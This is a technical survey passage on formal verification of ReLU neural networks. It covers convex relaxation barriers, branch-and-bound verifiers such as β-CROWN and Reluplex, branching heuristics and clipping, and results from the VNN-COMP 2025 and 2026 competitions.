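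The table gives results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong after some permitted change. A verifier gives an upper limit on this error by counting every image that it can't prove robust. The table compares these limits with results from an exact mixed-integer solver, which had an hour per problem. Where the solver ran out of time, the table gives a range that contains the true error.

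| Training | Change per pixel | True robust error | Limit from the best triangle LP | Limit from Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To improve Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| To improve Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

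For the network trained on attacked images, the LPs give a limit 9.75 percentage points below the fast bound but still at least 27 points above the true error, so they close at most 26% of the gap. In the last row they close 95% of it, but that network misclassifies 39% of the digits even when the images are unchanged, so the tight bound is of little use.

The barrier doesn't apply to a relaxation that links a ReLU to several of the neuron's inputs, as ReLU(z1) ≤ 1 + x2 does in the running example. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* builds a fast propagation method on tighter single-neuron constraints of this kind. In the paper's experiments, this method outperformed the strongest possible method limited by the barrier.

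### Which functions can each relaxation bound exactly?

Many ReLU networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines whether a function has any finite ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. Exact means that the bounds equal the function's true minimum and maximum on every input box.

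Consider |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives each ReLU the range [0, 1] and the sum the range [0, 2], although the true range is [0, 1]. The triangle relaxation bounds the two ReLUs above by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, so its upper bound is exact. No ReLU network for |x| makes interval arithmetic exact on every box.

The table covers continuous piecewise linear functions. "Yes" means every function in the class has at least one suitable network, and "no" means some function has none.

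| Inputs | Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| One | DeepPoly with every α fixed at 0, or every α at 1 | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| One | Triangle | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| One | Joint constraints on a whole layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two or more | Triangle | No | No | No |

Relaxations with the same entries can differ in how many networks they are exact for. Suppose a convex function of one input has n linear pieces. A one-layer network can compute it with a linear term and n − 1 ReLUs, each active either to the left or to the right of its breakpoint. The triangle relaxation is exact for all 2^(n−1) choices, while DeepPoly with α = 0 is exact for only one network of a closely related form.

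The triangle relaxation is already inexact for max(x1, x2), a function of only two inputs. The simplest network for this function is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the pre-activation lies in [−1, 1], and the relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding x2 gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 on the output, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1). The true maximum is 1, which we could find with a single evaluation at (1, 1) because the function never decreases when an input grows.

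Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network for this function avoids the problem. Such a network has finitely many linear pieces, so somewhere on the line x1 = x2 there is a small box in which each ReLU either is stable or switches exactly on that line. Within this box, they collapse the network layer by layer to

b + w1 x1 + w2 x2 + α ReLU(x1 − x2)

without loosening its triangle bounds. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which has the error above. On a box with sides of length s, that error is s/2.

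The theorem rules out exact bounds but not close ones. An earlier result, also by a group led by Baader, shows that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function to within that tolerance. On every box, even the network's interval bounds are within the tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum.

### A counterexample for joint constraints on a whole layer

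If a network has one hidden layer, joint constraints on all its neurons can always give exact bounds. The output is a linear function of the hidden layer's outputs, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull. This is why a joint constraint was enough in the running example and is also enough for x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

A second hidden layer can break this. Mao and colleagues give an example with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1]:

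z1 = −x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5

z2 = −x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5

u1 = ReLU(z1), u2 = ReLU(z2)

y = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the second hidden layer has four neurons.

The true minimum of y is 1. The sum z1 + z2 = −2x1 − 1 is at most 1, so if both first-layer neurons are on, u1 + u2 is at most 1 and y = 2 − u1 − u2 is at least 1. If either neuron is off, its output is 0 and its absolute-value term alone contributes 1 to y. The network reaches this minimum at (−1, 0), among other inputs.

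| Input (x1, x2) | Hidden outputs (u1, u2) | y |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| None | (1, 1) | 0 |

No input produces (1, 1), but this point is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex set that contains the real hidden outputs also contains it. Constraints on the second layer can't exclude it either, because they link that layer only to u1 and u2 and must be valid for every point that the first layer's relaxation allows. At (1, 1) the output is 0, so every layerwise convex relaxation returns a lower bound of at most 0 and can't prove the true property "y is at least 0.5", however many neurons in a layer it considers together.

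The error can be as large as we like. If we multiply the output weights by 1,000, the true minimum becomes 1,000 and the bound is still at most 0. Mao and colleagues prove that for every input polytope with more than one point, and every error T, some ReLU network has a lower bound that is too low by at least T. The same holds for upper bounds. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

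Scaling up the weights also widens the true output range, so a large absolute error might still be small relative to that range. Mao and colleagues rule this out with a second construction. For x in [−1, 1], let u1 = ReLU(x) and u2 = ReLU(1 − x). The product u1(u1 + u2 − 1) is 0 for every x, because either u1 is 0 or u1 + u2 is 1. But the convex hull of the hidden outputs contains (0.5, 1), the midpoint of (0, 2) and (1, 0), where the product is 0.25. If the later layers closely approximate a large multiple of this product, the true output range is narrow while the computed interval is very wide, and the ratio of their widths can be made arbitrarily large.

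This network has just one input, and according to the table above, joint constraints can bound every one-input function exactly. The two results are consistent because the result in the table lets us choose which network computes the function. The second construction computes an almost constant function in a way that makes it hard to bound.

### Relaxations that span several layers

Mao and colleagues show that a relaxation covering several consecutive layers at once can still be inexact if it covers only a fixed fraction of the network's depth. A constraint that links u1 and u2 directly to x1 and y could exclude the false minimum, so they insert layers between the two halves of the counterexample that pass their inputs on unchanged. The network still computes the same function, but with enough of these layers, no single constraint can link the first half to the second.

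Suppose the relaxation is allowed to cover 90% of the layers at a time. Mao and colleagues count each affine step and each ReLU step as a layer, so the counterexample has five layers. Adding 55 more brings the total to 60, and the relaxation can cover 54 of them at a time. No 54 consecutive layers can span the 55 added ones, so the lower bound is still at most 0. The same argument works for any fraction below 100%, and the errors can again be arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and extend it to other common activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh.

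The theorem doesn't cover relaxations that link all the layers at once, as an SDP does. But the SDP isn't exact either, since its bound in the running example was 2.41. Because verification is NP-hard, no relaxation can give exact bounds on every network in polynomial time unless P = NP.

### Adding neurons to make the bounds exact

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to recover exact bounds. The first adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, which leaves the network's real outputs unchanged. In the counterexample, y ranges from 1 to 2, so the new output is

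1 + ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(y − 2).

For every y, even an impossible one, the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and 1. A joint constraint can express this, so the relaxation gives the exact range [1, 2].

The clip needs only two extra neurons per output, but we have to know the exact minimum and maximum before we can build it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it impractical. The construction does prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be written as a ReLU network that joint constraints bound exactly on a given region.

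They contrast this with the theorem of Baader and colleagues about single-neuron relaxations, but the two results set different requirements. The clip is built for one input region, whereas Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box. For one region, we can nest the two ReLUs instead:

2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(y − 1)).

This clip also leaves every y between 1 and 2 unchanged, and interval arithmetic alone bounds the output exactly. Intervals place the original y in [0, 4], so the inner ReLU is at least 0, the outer one lies in [0, 1], and the final output lies in [1, 2]. With the first clip, intervals would give [−1, 4]. Joint constraints therefore have no special advantage when the region is fixed and we already know the answer, but on max(x1, x2) they are exact on every box without any clip.

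### Splitting the input region

The second way is to divide the input region into convex parts. A layerwise joint relaxation is exact on a part if the part's reachable values at each layer also form a convex set, because taking the convex hull then adds no unreachable points.

For the counterexample, three parts are enough:

- Where z1 and z2 are both at most 1, the hidden outputs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and y = 2 − u1 − u2.
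- Where z1 is at least 1, u2 is 0, and y = u1.
- Where z2 is at least 1, u1 is 0, and y = u2.

The relaxation gives the exact minimum, 1, on each part. The network has six linear pieces over these inputs, but we need only three parts. In the first part, z1 and z2 can still change sign.

Joint relaxation can avoid exponentially many case splits. A network can compute the maximum of d inputs by taking the maximum of the first two, then comparing the result with the third, and so on. According to Mao and colleagues, a verifier with single-neuron relaxations has to split this network into 2^(d−1) cases to get exact bounds on [0, 1]^d, which is 512 cases for ten inputs. The joint relaxation needs no splits, and its number of constraints grows linearly with d.

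They also prove that, in the worst case, the joint relaxation needs no more cases than the single-neuron verifier, but this assumes that the single-neuron verifier keeps splitting until every neuron is stable. A verifier that only has to prove a property can stop much earlier. For example, with two inputs, the triangle relaxation proves without splitting that the maximum is at most 1.6.

Fewer cases don't guarantee a shorter running time either, because each case takes more computation. The verifier has to find the convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs, check whether the sets stay convex, and choose a good way to divide them. Mao and colleagues only outline such an algorithm and leave a practical version to future work. They note that Ferrari and colleagues got better overall results by applying joint constraints before splitting. Shmuel and Katz also add theirs before splitting.

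### How loose are the bounds on trained networks?

Mao and colleagues prove that networks with very loose bounds exist. Their constructions choose weights that put the false minimum where no real hidden output lies, and the result for several layers also needs many layers that do nothing. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce either, so the error on a trained network has to be measured.

Salman and colleagues measured the gap on ten images from each data set by comparing the largest change per pixel that they could prove safe with the smallest change at which an attack succeeded. For digit classifiers with ordinary training or training on attacked images, the smallest successful change was 1.5 to 5 times the largest proved safe. For digit classifiers trained to improve Wong and Kolter's bound, the ratio was less than 1.5. For colour photographs, it was between 1.5 and 2 for all the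 networks. Some of each gap may come from the attack rather than the bounds. Untrained networks with random weights gave similar results, so noticeably loose bounds don't require specially chosen weights.

Even intervals can give good results on networks trained with them. Gowal and colleagues achieved the best verified accuracy of the time this way. Baader and colleagues report that the leading training methods in 2023 still used intervals, although this severely reduced accuracy on unchanged images. They suggest that tighter relaxations could allow more accurate networks, because more networks would have exact bounds. But they also cite Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training problem much harder to optimise.

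## How does splitting the problem turn loose bounds into a proof?

A bound that is too loose over the whole input region may be tight enough over each part of it. Verifiers therefore split the region wherever the bound is too loose to prove the property, and repeat until they have proved it on every part. This procedure, called branch and bound, is the basis of most complete verifiers.

### The algorithm

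The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem off the list. If the list is empty, return "proved".
2. Compute a bound on the output over the subproblem.
3. If the bound proves the property there, go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input, such as the one where the bound is worst. If the output is unsafe, return "violated".
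5. Otherwise, split the subproblem in two, add both halves to the list and go back to step 1.

A "proved" answer is sound because the parts cover the whole region and each has a valid bound. The subproblems form a tree with the original problem at the root, and each requires one bound computation.

A proof has to deal with every subproblem, so the order in which this basic version takes them off the list makes no difference to it. But with a good order, the verifier can find a violation sooner. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, ran two tools on 500 image problems. Oliva, which first explores the subproblems most likely to contain a violation, found 44 counterexamples and 284 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 7 and 364.

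### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

Linear bounds give y ≤ 3 on the full square of the running example, so they can't prove that "y is at most 2.5". Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of z1:

- If z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, so y = ReLU(z2) ≤ 2. This case is proved.
- If z1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs z1, but the second still needs its upper line. The bound is y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, which still reaches 3, at (1, 1).

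At (1, 1), z1 is 2, where the upper line already touched the ReLU. All the error there comes from z2, so the verifier splits the second case on z2:

- If z2 ≤ 0, then y = z1 ≤ 2.
- If z2 ≥ 0, then y = z1 + z2 = 2x1 ≤ 2.

This completes the proof with five bound computations.

Splitting on signs makes the method complete because the number of unstable neurons is finite. Once the verifier fixes all their signs, a single linear piece remains, and a linear program finds the exact extreme output and an input that produces it. Either that output is safe, which proves the case, or the input is a counterexample. Some combinations of signs match no inputs, and the linear program detects this too.

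### Splitting the input box

The verifier can also cut the square itself and recalculate the neurons' ranges on each part:

- For x1 ≤ 0, both pre-activations lie in [−2, 1]. The upper lines give y ≤ (2x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3, so this half is proved.
- For x1 ≥ 0, they lie in [−1, 2], and the lines give y ≤ (4x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 8/3, which is still too high.

Cutting the second half at x2 = 0 leaves two small squares. In the upper one, z1 is never negative and z2 lies in [−1, 1], so

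y ≤ z1 + (z2 + 1)/2 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

The lower square gives the same bound by symmetry. This proof also takes five bound computations.

The neuron splits above also prove the tighter property "y is at most 2", since no final case has a bound above 2. Input splits with the same linear bounds never finish proving it. In a box with sides of length s at the corner (1, 1), z2 ranges from −s to s, and the upper bound is 2 + s/2, which is above 2 for every positive s. If the limit is 2.01 instead, repeated halving finishes once the corner box has sides of 1/64. Input splitting can therefore prove any property that holds with some margin, but it can run forever when there is no margin.

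### Few inputs or few unstable neurons

Input splitting works well when the network has few inputs. If five inputs contribute equally to a first-layer neuron, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by 10%. With 784 pixels, it narrows the neuron's range by about 0.06%, and halving every pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes. Li and colleagues therefore consider input splitting impractical for images and split on neurons instead.

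Each neuron split removes one neuron's relaxation error completely, so neuron splitting works well when few neurons are unstable, as is often the case in a small box around one image. Input splitting suits an ACAS Xu network with a wide input region, where a large share of the 300 neurons may be unstable but there are only five inputs to cut. Halving one of those inputs tightens the ranges of many neurons at once. *Clip-and-Verify* uses input splits for ACAS Xu and control problems and neuron splits for image classifiers.

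### Reluplex splits only when it has to

Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, searches for a violation and postpones the case splits. It treats each neuron's pre-activation z and output a as separate variables. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints but may break the rule a = max(0, z). Reluplex then repairs the pairs that break the rule, one at a time. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex sometimes has to split on a ReLU to guarantee that it finishes, but that in many cases the repairs are enough.

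Suppose Reluplex looks for an output of 2.6 in the running example. The simplex method might return the input (1, 1) with z1 = a1 = 2, z2 = 0 and a2 = 0.6. The second pair is wrong, since a2 should be 0. Raising z2 to 0.6 fixes it but moves x2 to 0.4, which lowers z1 to 1.4. If a1 is lowered to match, a2 must rise to 1.2 to keep the total at 2.6, and the second pair is wrong again. No sequence of repairs can succeed because no input gives this output, so Reluplex eventually splits and finds every case impossible. If it looks for an output of 2 instead, the same input with a2 = 0 satisfies every rule, so Reluplex finds a counterexample without splitting.

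As it runs, Reluplex also derives tighter bounds on the variables and analyses conflicts between them. Katz and colleagues say these features are crucial to its speed, and report that it handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

### The same search inside a mixed-integer solver

Tjeng and colleagues leave the splitting to a general-purpose mixed-integer solver. The encoding gives each unstable neuron with bounds l and u a variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

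a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1, the constraints reduce to a = z, so the neuron is on. With δ = 0, they force a = 0 and z ≤ 0, so it's off. The solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives exactly the triangle relaxation, so y ≤ 3 in the example. It then branches on the δ variables. Setting δ1 to 0 or 1 is the same split as z1 ≤ 0 or z1 ≥ 0.

Good values of l and u tighten every triangle in the search, which is why Tjeng and colleagues' solver searched so few nodes when it computed the bounds locally. The approach is limited by having to solve a linear program at each node. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, describe it as needing too much computation for large networks.

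### β-CROWN: split constraints without a linear program

Bound propagation is much faster than solving a linear program, but on its own it can't restrict the inputs to those that satisfy a constraint such as z1 ≥ 0. It can replace the first ReLU with z1, but it still evaluates the final bound over the whole input box.

This can ruin completeness. In the case where both neurons of the example are on, y = 2x1, and the true minimum is 0 because z1 + z2 = 2x1 can't be negative there. Plain bound propagation minimises 2x1 over the full square and gets −2. It would therefore fail to prove "y is at least −0.5" in this case, even though no unstable neuron is left to split. (Here a lower slope of 0 proves the property before any split, but a large network may have no such shortcut.)

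Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, attach a multiplier β of at least 0 to each split constraint. Since z1 and z2 are non-negative in this case, subtracting multiples of them can only lower the expression:

y ≥ z1 + z2 − β1 z1 − β2 z2.

The bound is the old −2 when both multipliers are 0 and rises to 0, the exact minimum, when both are 1. For a neuron that is off, its multiplier's term has the opposite sign. The method tunes the β values and the slopes α together by gradient steps, and any non-negative β values give a valid bound. With the best α and β, the bound equals the linear program's if both methods use the same ranges for the hidden neurons.

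The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect an empty case. Add a third neuron with z3 = x1 + 0.5 and consider the case where it is off while z1 and z2 are on. No input satisfies this, because x1 would have to be both at most −0.5 and at least 0. The case also requires z1 + z2 − 2z3 to be non-negative, but it equals −1 for every input. Subtracting t times this expression raises the lower bound by t, so the verifier can raise the bound without limit and discard the case.

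A graphics processor can bound thousands of cases in parallel this way. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound that uses linear programs on a common benchmark of colour photographs.

### Reusing what a finished case proves

Basic branch and bound discards a case once it is proved, but the proof contains information about other cases. If no violation has both neuron 1 and neuron 3 off, then any violation must satisfy

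δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

BICCOS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, adds such constraints to every remaining subproblem as cutting planes. They exclude some inputs, but only ones that the verifier has already proved safe. BICCOS also tries to strengthen each constraint by removing neurons that the proof didn't need, and it builds several shallow trees before the main search to collect more constraints.

The running example benefits from both steps. One shallow tree proves the property when z1 ≤ 0, so any violation needs δ1 = 1. A second tree starts with z2 and proves the property when z2 ≤ 0, so any violation also needs δ2 = 1. Together these leave y = 2x1 ≤ 2, which proves the property without another split. In the original tree, the verifier proved the case z2 ≤ 0 only under the added condition z1 ≥ 0. Strengthening would remove that unnecessary condition.

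On a large network, the mixed-integer solver that GCP-CROWN uses to generate cuts may return none in time. In the *Clip-and-Verify* experiments on one set of 30 image problems, β-CROWN without cuts proved 20, while GCP-CROWN and BICCOS each proved 25. GCP-CROWN took an average of 64 seconds and BICCOS took 32.

A verifier can also reuse information from earlier runs. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record each combination of signs that the Marabou verifier rules out, called a conflict. A later run on the same network can reuse these conflicts if its input region lies inside the old one and its unsafe set is no larger. A SAT solver, a program that handles true/false constraints, checks each new case against the stored conflicts and works out which other signs they force.

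They tested this on searches for the largest safe change to an image. Such a search tries a sequence of radii, and each run can reuse conflicts only from runs with larger radii. Reuse raised the number of digits finished within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000 and cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds.

A second test combined both kinds of split. Marabou had five seconds to prove each property of a spacecraft controller by splitting neurons. If it failed, the program halved the widest input range and gave each half 1.5 times as long, repeating this for any half it still couldn't prove. On the 491 problems that needed at least one input split, reuse cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. In a third test, on explanations of traffic-sign classifications, reuse made almost no difference to the final result.

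### Which split comes first?

The choice of split changes the size of the tree even in the example. In the input proof above, we cut x1 first and needed five bound computations. If we cut x2 first, both halves have a bound of 8/3, so both need another cut and the total rises to seven.

BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much each neuron split would improve the output bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. FSB shortlists splits by these estimates, then tries each one before choosing. Li and colleagues' rule, DRG, instead looks at the input where the current bound fails. In an earlier example, neuron A had range [−2, 18] and neuron B had range [−4, 4]. If the failing input puts A at 8 and B at 0, A's upper line is too high by 1 and B's by 2, so DRG splits B when the two have equal influence on the output. DRG ignores errors in the lower lines because tuning α can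 already reduce those.

The table compares the three rules on 100 problems for each network, with mean values and the median number of branches in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs, deep | 1,699 (1), 9.8 s | 8 (0), 7.1 s | 6 (0), 10.3 s |
| Colour photographs, wide | 33,533 (5), 25.2 s | 52,884 (4), 30.9 s | 19,768 (3), 19.6 s |
| Colour photographs, base | 63,474 (52), 40.7 s | 48,757 (50), 29.4 s | 34,936 (32), 26.1 s |
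| Digits | 911 (0), 8.5 s | 996 (0), 9.6 s | 651 (0), 8.4 s |

FSB has the fewest branches on all four networks and the shortest mean time on three, even though each of its decisions takes longer. Li and colleagues present DRG as an improvement on BaBSR, and it does better than BaBSR on two of the networks. The median branch counts are tiny compared with the means, so a few hard problems account for nearly all the branches.

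In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look two splits ahead, but only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems. In Marabou, their rule counts how many neurons become stable in each half and favours splits with balanced counts. If the counts are a and b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1), so 5 and 5 score about 2.3, while 9 and 1 score about 0.8.

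Looking ahead raised Marabou's time on one easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds. On a hard problem, it took 7 seconds but cut the total time from 538 seconds to 66. It also raised the number of problems solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235, although the gains on digit classifiers were small and one combination solved three fewer. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, looking ahead led to just two more solved problems across six benchmarks but reduced the average time on all of them.

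Ren and colleagues use FSB to choose neurons and focus on reducing the number of bound computations. Their tool, BMiner, fixes several neurons at once and predicts how many it needs from the bound's progress. If a margin's lower bound rises from −4 to −3 after four splits, BMiner assumes a linear trend and predicts that the bound will reach 0 after 16. It checks that point directly, then searches nearby for the first point where the proof succeeds. It still has to handle the branches it passed on the way. On average, BMiner took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network, but in the worst case it took almost 17% longer.

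### Clipping away the part already proved

Even a bound that fails over a whole box usually proves the property on part of it. On the full square of the example, the linear bound is y ≤ x1 + 2. This is at most 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so only inputs with x1 in [0.5, 1] are left. On this smaller box, both pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 2], and the upper lines give

y ≤ 0.8(z1 + 0.5) + 0.8(z2 + 0.5) = 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

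The property is proved with two bound computations and no splits.

*Clip-and-Verify* calls this relaxed clipping. For one linear constraint, a short formula gives the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs. The verifier clips after each input split, so it can apply the parent's constraint to both halves. A neuron split also provides a constraint, because bound propagation has already bounded the neuron by a linear function of the input.

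A box can't represent every constraint well. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, for example, the smallest box around the remaining half of the square is still the full square, so a neuron with pre-activation 2x1 + x2 keeps its upper bound of 3. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to the neuron, again with a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1, subtracting x1 + x2 from the pre-activation leaves x1, so the upper bound drops to 1. This is tighter but requires a separate calculation for each neuron, so on large networks the verifier does it only for the neurons that seem to matter most.

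### Fast bounds or tight bounds?

The total time is the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time for each. In the example, a joint constraint needs one subproblem, linear bounds need five, and interval arithmetic needs seven (it halves x2 twice, which gives four strips, each with a bound of 2.5). The tightest method isn't necessarily the fastest, because finding the joint constraint also takes time.

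*Clip-and-Verify* measures this trade-off by changing the bounds on a fixed benchmark. The last column below is the total time divided by the number of subproblems. It's an average rate because the graphics processor handles many at once.

| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Total time | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controllers (lsnc) | None | 142,293,985 | 115 s | 0.8 µs |
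| | Relaxed | 66,412,652 | 98 s | 1.5 µs |
| | Complete | 5,334,421 | 84 s | 16 µs |
| ACAS Xu | None | 7,154,387 | 281 s | 39 µs |
| | Relaxed | 2,557,715 | 150 s | 59 µs |
| | Complete | 1,533,068 | 169 s | 110 µs |
| Networks in computer systems (nn4sys) | None | 4,440,252 | 1,581 s | 356 µs |
| | Relaxed | 2,300,894 | 1,166 s | 507 µs |
| | Complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846 s | 1,329 µs |

A tighter bound saves time only if it reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the time for each. On the controllers, complete clipping made each subproblem about 20 times slower but cut their number by a factor of 27. Each level of splitting doubles the tree, so this is roughly the effect of ending every branch between four and five levels sooner. On the computer-systems benchmark, complete clipping removed only 7% more subproblems than relaxed clipping and made each one 2.6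 times slower. It took the longest in total despite having the fewest subproblems.

The extra tightness mattered most on three harder control problems with a three-day limit, as *Clip-and-Verify*'s presentation shows. Without clipping, the verifier solved one problem in 1,602 seconds and timed out on the other two. Relaxed clipping solved the first in 484 seconds and the second in 209,504. Complete clipping solved all three, in 142, 78,818 and 104,614 seconds. On the second problem, complete clipping still examined 1.1 billion subproblems, compared with 2.6 billion for relaxed clipping.

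Splitting neurons produces a similar pattern on image classifiers. The table gives the number of problems each method proved and its average time on those problems, so proving harder problems can raise a method's average.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20, 29 s | 25, 32 s | 27, 46 s | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60, 9 s | 63, 17 s | 64, 12 s | 72 |
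| cifar100 | 119, 8 s | 121, 9 s | 131, 8 s | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135, 9 s | 138, 10 s | 144, 10 s | 157 |

### Exponential growth and time limits

None of these improvements removes the worst case. If the verifier has to fix all U unstable neurons on every branch, the tree has 2^U leaves. At a million leaves per second, close to the fastest rate in the clipping table, 30 neurons take 18 minutes and 50 neurons take about 36 years. Ten times the computing time allows only three more neurons.

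When a verifier reaches its time limit and returns "unknown", the worst bound across all cases, finished or not, is still valid for the whole region. If the verifier stops after splitting the example at x1 = 0, its two bounds are 4/3 and 8/3, so it has proved that y is at most 8/3. This bound establishes the property "y is at most 2.7" but leaves "y is at most 2.5" undecided.

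## Which networks can be verified today?

Researchers compare verifiers every year by running them on the same problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track in July 2026. The time limit averaged 141 seconds per problem. The networks ranged from synthetic test cases with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. All but two of the 209 problems α,β-CROWN didn't solve involve networks that read or generate images.

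A verifier wouldn't necessarily succeed on 94% of the networks in use. A benchmark (a set of related problems) enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and its proposers often shrink or simplify the networks first.

### The 2026 competition

Each team chose one of three cloud computers that cost the same to rent. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, while the other two each have fewer cores and a graphics processor. The eight highest-placed tools all ran on the one with 32 cores and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

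A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for an "unknown" or a timeout. There is no bonus for speed. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Without this scaling, one benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification problems would count far more than the 18 problems on the largest network.

| Tool | Score (out of 2,400) | Proved | Violated | Total solved |
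|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
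| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

Bright solved more problems than NNV or CORA but scored lower, because it entered only 11 benchmarks. NeuralSAT would have finished third without the penalties for wrong answers.

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when the main track had 16 benchmarks and an extended track had nine. Kaulen and colleagues give it 1,566.9 points out of 1,600 and 2,575 solved problems. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 points and 2,437 problems, and PyRAT third with 1,228.4 points and 2,092 problems. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks, so the totals for the two years aren't comparable. The organisers drew the same conclusion both times: the best tools run linear bound propagation on a graphics processor and split the problem by branch and bound.

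The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, tuned slopes and a mixed-integer solver, with its own branch and bound. It finished less than 3% behind the winner, which builds on years of published research.

The participants wrote many of the problems themselves, which could favour their own tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks. But if we leave those seven out, α,β-CROWN still has or shares the best score on all the other 17, and the order of the top four tools doesn't change. Tuning is harder to correct for. Teams may choose settings for each benchmark, which an engineer with a new network wouldn't have.

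SuperSimple suggests what such an engineer could expect. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote it as a deliberately basic entry. It runs a standard attack to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs. Splitting therefore seems to matter much more for proofs than for finding violations, though the gap is partly artificial because the proposers of three image benchmarks had removed the problems that CROWN could easily prove. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. It solved 149 of 150 problems on a malware-detection benchmark, so basic methods are enough for some networks.

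### ACAS Xu, then and now

The original runs on the aircraft networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems within the 116-second limit, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47.

Most of them took far less than the limit. On the first 45 problems in the organisers' list, all of which involve proving a true property, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds each, not counting start-up time. NNV, which uses star sets, took between 19 and 98 seconds on the ones it solved. Newer hardware accounts for part of the progress since 2017, but all these tools ran on equally expensive machines. SuperSimple solved only 92 of the 186 problems, so bounds without splitting are not enough for about half.

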